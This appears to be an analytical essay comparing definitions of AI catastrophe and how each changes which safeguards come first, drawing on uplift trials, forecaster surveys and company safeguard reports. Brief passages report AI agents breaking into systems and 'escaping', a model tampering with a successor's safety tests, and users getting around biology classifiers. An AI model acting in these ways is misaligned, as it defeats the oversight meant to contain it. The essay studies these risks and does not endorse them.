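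In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (2020), Hong, Wang and Lanz gave 284 people a story about a crash and varied whether the driver was a human or an AI system. Participants blamed the AI driver more. They also blamed either kind of driver more when the victim died, although the outcome is weak evidence of how well the driver drove.

The two results are compatible, since people may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone and leniently when they can also blame a human. If so, they would blame AI readily for the agents' break-ins and too little for Minab, where people and software shared the work. Both experiments used invented car crashes, so this is only a guess about war. Albergotti's description of an immediate rush to blame AI for the strike is some evidence against it.

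EconoTimes reports that in October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed AI had helped with targeting at Minab but that a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this doesn't show how much control that person had. Someone who has to review 100 targets in an eight-hour shift, for example, has less than five minutes for each. Even if a person made the final decision, they might have decided differently without the software, so the but-for question remains open.

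### The verdicts

If every voluntary human act broke the causal chain, AI would be a cause only of the agents' break-ins, in which nobody is known to have died. AI has a larger role under the other tests, but several of their results depend on evidence that is still missing.

| Test | Minab strike | Chatbot suicides | Agent escapes | DeepSeek share fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | No | Arguable if the chatbot encouraged the act | Yes, though Anthropic's models had false information | No |
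| Misuse | No public evidence | No, except in OpenAI's broader sense | No | No |
| Contributing tool | Probably | Probably, if the families' accounts are accurate | No, the agents acted themselves | No |
| Human reaction | No | No | No | Yes |
| But-for test | Unclear, but Maven's speed may have mattered | Differs by person and is in dispute | Yes | Yes, at least for the timing |
| Material contribution | Probably, if staff relied on Maven | Plausible, and easier to show than but-for causation | Yes | Yes, if a fall in share prices counts as harm |

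## Which safeguards each definition puts first

Which safeguards to put first depends partly on which AI catastrophes you count. The table applies four definitions to the 1,000 imagined futures. The route with the most catastrophes comes first, on the assumption that every safeguard costs the same and works equally well on its own route.

| What counts | Futures that count | Safeguards that come first |
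|---|---|---|
| AI kills ten million people on its own | 10 autonomous action | Alignment research and monitoring |
| The same, or someone misuses AI to kill them | 10 autonomous action, 15 misuse | Access limits, refusals and security |
| Ten million people die who would have lived without AI | 10 autonomous action, 15 misuse, 20 bad advice, 5 wars over AI | Human review and testing in use |
| A tenth of humanity dies that would have lived without AI | 8 autonomous action, 2 misuse, 5 wars of either kind | Alignment research and monitoring |

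Four people could agree on everything that happens in these futures and still fund three different kinds of work. Real safeguards also differ in cost and effectiveness, because each one blocks a particular step toward the harm.

### Breaking a step on each route

When an AI system acts autonomously, the danger lies in what it chooses to do. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend, so that a system controlling missiles would not fire them without orders. Nobody can yet guarantee this, so developers also monitor their systems and try to stop harmful actions before they are complete. Monitoring depends on people acting on what they see. An OpenAI team noticed its agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but testing resumed anyway.

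Alignment doesn't prevent misuse, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to a murderer. Safeguards against misuse are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a risky biology question, a less capable model answers instead. Attackers can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, so Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The stronger model still doesn't answer professional questions in fields such as virology.

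Classifiers cannot stop someone who steals the model's weights and runs a copy without the classifiers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 therefore lists security against theft alongside classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, and rewards for people who report ways to bypass them.

Bad advice does harm when people rely on it. Human review can prevent this, but only if the reviewer has enough time and a separate source of information. An official who reads only the AI summary of the satellite pictures can't tell when it is wrong. Testing in use means checking a system where people depend on it. For example, a ministry could mix pictures of past military exercises into the system's normal work and count how often it reports an invasion.

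Safeguards against a war over AI should aim to stop a government from deciding to attack out of fear. A direct line between leaders lets one side explain a suspicious movement before the other responds. An agreement with inspections lets governments check claims about data centres, although it would do little about the bluff over tracking submarines.

Preventing wars could also reduce other risks from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters how various events would change their estimates. The median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, rising to 40% if at least two major powers were formally at war for a year or more by 2030. The war itself might not cause the extra risk, since the same tensions could lead to both.

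Blocking any single step would not prevent cumulative harm, so the main safeguard is resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. For example, foreign ministries could keep diplomats who can negotiate without AI, and power companies could keep staff who can run the grid by hand.

### Why DeepMind works on two routes

Google DeepMind's safety paper, by Shah and colleagues, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering and structural risks to other institutions. The paper describes the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment. This helps explain the choice, because an adversary looks for gaps in a safeguard and may try to evade testing, while mistakes involve no such intent.

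The strength of the argument about mistakes depends on how much harm an event must do to count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents.

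A definition with a threshold of 50 deaths would therefore give high priority to testing AI in power grids and hospitals. DeepMind could reply that its paper is about much more severe harm, which an error in one grid is unlikely to cause, and that the company running the grid is better placed to do the testing. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is about who should do the testing, which would still be needed.

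### One safeguard, two groups of forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues collected extinction forecasts, which allow a similar calculation with real estimates. The table adds together each group's median forecasts for three routes to extinction and compares two safeguards, one that halves only the risk from misuse and one that halves only the risk that AI intentionally causes extinction.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
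|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Sum of the three | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| Misuse as a share of the sum | 3% | 50% |
| Risk removed by halving misuse | 0.25 points (1.6% of the sum) | 0.015 points (25%) |
| Risk removed by halving intentional extinction | 6 points (39%) | 0.01 points (17%) |

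If the two safeguards cost the same, the concerned group should start with alignment and the sceptics with preventing misuse. But halving misuse removes about 17 times as much risk by the concerned group's figures as by the sceptics', even though misuse makes up a much smaller share of the concerned group's total. Each group can therefore use the shares to decide what to do first, but it needs the absolute figures to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

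These sums are rough because medians do not strictly add and the sceptics' figures are so small that rounding matters. The misuse figures also leave out attackers who cause extinction without meaning to, and counting them would raise the share for misuse in both groups.

Cost can reverse either group's priorities. For the concerned group, halving the risk of intentional extinction removes 24 times as much risk as halving the risk from misuse, but if it costs 30 times as much, misuse should come first. For the sceptics, alignment should come first if halving the risk of intentional extinction costs less than two thirds as much as halving the risk from misuse.

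Tractability, or how much progress a given effort is likely to make, also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle. The median concerned participant's forecast of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Both groups gave such a solution only a 5% chance.

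Taken literally, the concerned group's answers imply a risk of about 26% without a solution and 2% with one. Research that raised the chance of a solution from 5% to 6% would cut the risk by about 0.24 percentage points, almost exactly as much as halving misuse. The comparison is loose because existential catastrophe includes collapse as well as extinction, and because a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted. But it shows that a large danger with uncertain remedies can deserve about as much effort as a small one with good remedies.

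The definition of harm also changes which misuse safeguards are relevant. When the two groups considered misery as well as death, the main example of misuse was a worldwide surveillance state. A chatbot that refuses questions about viruses would not stop a government from building such a state with its own AI. Courts, elections and limits on police powers would matter more.

### How much AI helps attackers

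Refusals and access limits can remove only the help AI would otherwise give. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, by comparing the results of people given AI models with those of people who have only the internet. Most public trials concern biology.

Early trials found little benefit from giving people AI models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a RAND trial with only 15 teams, randomly assigned to plan a biological attack on paper with or without the AI models of summer 2023. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally viable. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. People with the model did slightly better, but the differences could have been due to chance.

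By 2025, AI models were beating most specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such models could help beginners with difficult problems at a computer. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming experience worked either with AI throughout or without it throughout.

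Participants were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. With AI, they also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a beginner's help, so many participants were not using them well. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

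Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

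The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI were further ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about 2.6 times. The models sometimes gave wrong information that beginners couldn't recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

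The two 2025 studies are compatible, because someone can know what to do without being able to do it by hand. If most beginners fail because they lack practical skill, blocking written answers will prevent fewer attacks than the written test results suggest. Better models could change that, and the models in both studies are now more than a year old.

The largest trial so far is Amazon's, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. It tested an unreleased model with 527 people with limited training, who wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group worked without the model, one worked with it, and a third wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

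Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model met this standard only for radiological weapons, although experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model no longer met the standard when retested. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

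People with more training may benefit more from AI help. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan catastrophic scenarios. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, though none of the plans was fully workable.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 partly by having experts use the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. A review by MCNAIR criticises Anthropic for basing so much of its conclusion about new kinds of weapon on such exercises, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. The criticism is fair, because ratings without a control group can't show how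 well the same people would have done with a search engine.

The trials give good evidence that AI helps people answer difficult biology questions, and weaker evidence that it helps beginners do the work. They don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, so they can't give the probability of an epidemic.

### Forecasting epidemics without deciding their cause

To estimate that probability, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The survey asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts.

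| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None, the experts' baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards added | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people from getting around AI models' refusals, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this reduction is equivalent to saving at least 850 lives a year on average.

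In this design, forecasters estimate the chance of an epidemic under two sets of conditions, and AI's effect is the difference, so nobody has to decide whether AI "caused" a particular epidemic. At the baseline, the experts' figures would mean 3 epidemics in 1,000 years like 2028, compared with 15 if AI matched the virologists. AI would account for the 12 extra epidemics, even if investigators could never tell which 12 they were. This is close to the epidemiologists' count of excess cases. A judge would still have to decide whether people had caused an epidemic, which can be difficult.

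The method also counts routes that a narrow definition might miss. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, used a similar question and included laboratory accidents in its definition of a human-caused outbreak. If AI led more people to do risky research and one of them released a virus by mistake, the outbreak would raise the total whether or not anyone classified it as misuse.

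However, the difference between two forecasts doesn't always measure AI's effect. Forecasters who learned that AI had matched the virologists might also expect faster progress elsewhere, or weaker regulation. The baseline already includes whatever AI abilities the experts expected, so it doesn't describe a world without AI. Screening orders for genetic material would also stop some attackers who never used AI. If screening alone would have cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, a risk of 0.4% with both safeguards would mean AI still doubled the danger.

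Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If their other answers were right, the annual risk might already have been close to 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have expected safeguards to work, or may have thought a written test was weak evidence of practical skill.

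The laboratory trial supports the second explanation. Before seeing its results, the median participant in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the beginners with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Among those who answered again afterwards, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a success rate five times as high in the laboratory to multiply the risk by less than five.

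The same approach could be useful for wars and slow decline, where causes are harder to separate. In the 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress by 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Each expert had to decide what "AI-related" meant, and some thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Comparing the chance of a catastrophe from any cause under slow and rapid progress would avoid this problem and also subtract the catastrophes that AI prevents.

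### When one safeguard covers several routes

Some safeguards protect against several kinds of harm, so they are useful under more than one definition of catastrophe. Securing a model's weights protects them from theft and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misalignment. Screening orders for genetic material could stop either a terrorist or an AI system acting alone. Someone unsure which definition is right could start with measures like these.

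This is good advice, but the rank of even a broad safeguard depends on how much each route contributes to the total risk. Suppose one safeguard cuts the risk from each of the three extinction routes in the earlier table by 20%, while another halves only the risk from misuse. By the concerned group's figures, the broad safeguard removes 3.1 percentage points of risk and the narrow one 0.25. By the sceptics' figures, the broad safeguard removes 0.012 points and the narrow one 0.015.

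Safeguards with the same name can also differ in practice. A monitor that screens for questions about viruses will not detect a model tampering with its successor's safety tests, and one that tracks agents inside an AI company will not detect a minister accepting a bad summary. Each monitor needs its own examples of harmful behaviour and its own staff to respond.

Some safeguards reduce one risk while increasing another. Moving an AI project to a secret, well-guarded site protects it from thieves, but may frighten a rival government that can no longer see what is happening inside. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a limit can keep a dangerous ability from foreign attackers, but a rival could see it as evidence that the United States is trying to dominate the technology.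 Strict biology classifiers can also slow down a scientist who is working on a vaccine.

Slowing AI development might help with every route to catastrophe, because it gives people more time to prepare. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that an enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the median sceptic's risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%. A longer pause might do more, but it would also delay AI's benefits and require agreement among governments that distrust one another, so its supporters still have to explain which dangers justify it.

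The objection is strongest for cheap measures that protect against several routes to catastrophe and do little harm, such as basic security. These can be adopted before people agree on a definition. The objection is weaker for expensive measures, or when a government has to choose between hiring alignment researchers and retraining diplomats.

### Where the effort goes

AI companies' published safety work focuses mainly on misuse and autonomous action by AI systems. All five company frameworks compared earlier concentrate on one or both.

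Some of this work took considerable effort. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find their 527 participants, and recruited dozens of specialists to score the plans. Anthropic considered the possible harm from its new model catastrophic, so it blocked nearly all biology questions despite the commercial cost. A company equally worried about bad advice might limit how governments use its models in a crisis, or pay for tests inside foreign ministries.

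Governments have also concentrated on dangers they can connect to a particular model. The June suspension limited access to two models, and California's law and Europe's Code of Practice both list things that a model might do or help someone do. But governments pay for diplomats, power-grid inspectors and public health services too, which protect against several of the neglected routes without appearing in any AI safety budget. A review of AI policy alone would therefore understate what governments do about these routes.

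Spending figures divided by route would be better evidence but, as with lists of risks by cause, one item could fit in more than one category. If a company spends $10 million on securing its model weights, an accountant could put the money under misuse, autonomous action or both.

The current division of effort also reflects what each organisation can do. An AI company can train a classifier but can't set up a hotline between two presidents. Hospitals, power companies and their inspectors are responsible for much of the work on infrastructure errors, which the 2026 panel ranked among the most likely sources of a harmful event.
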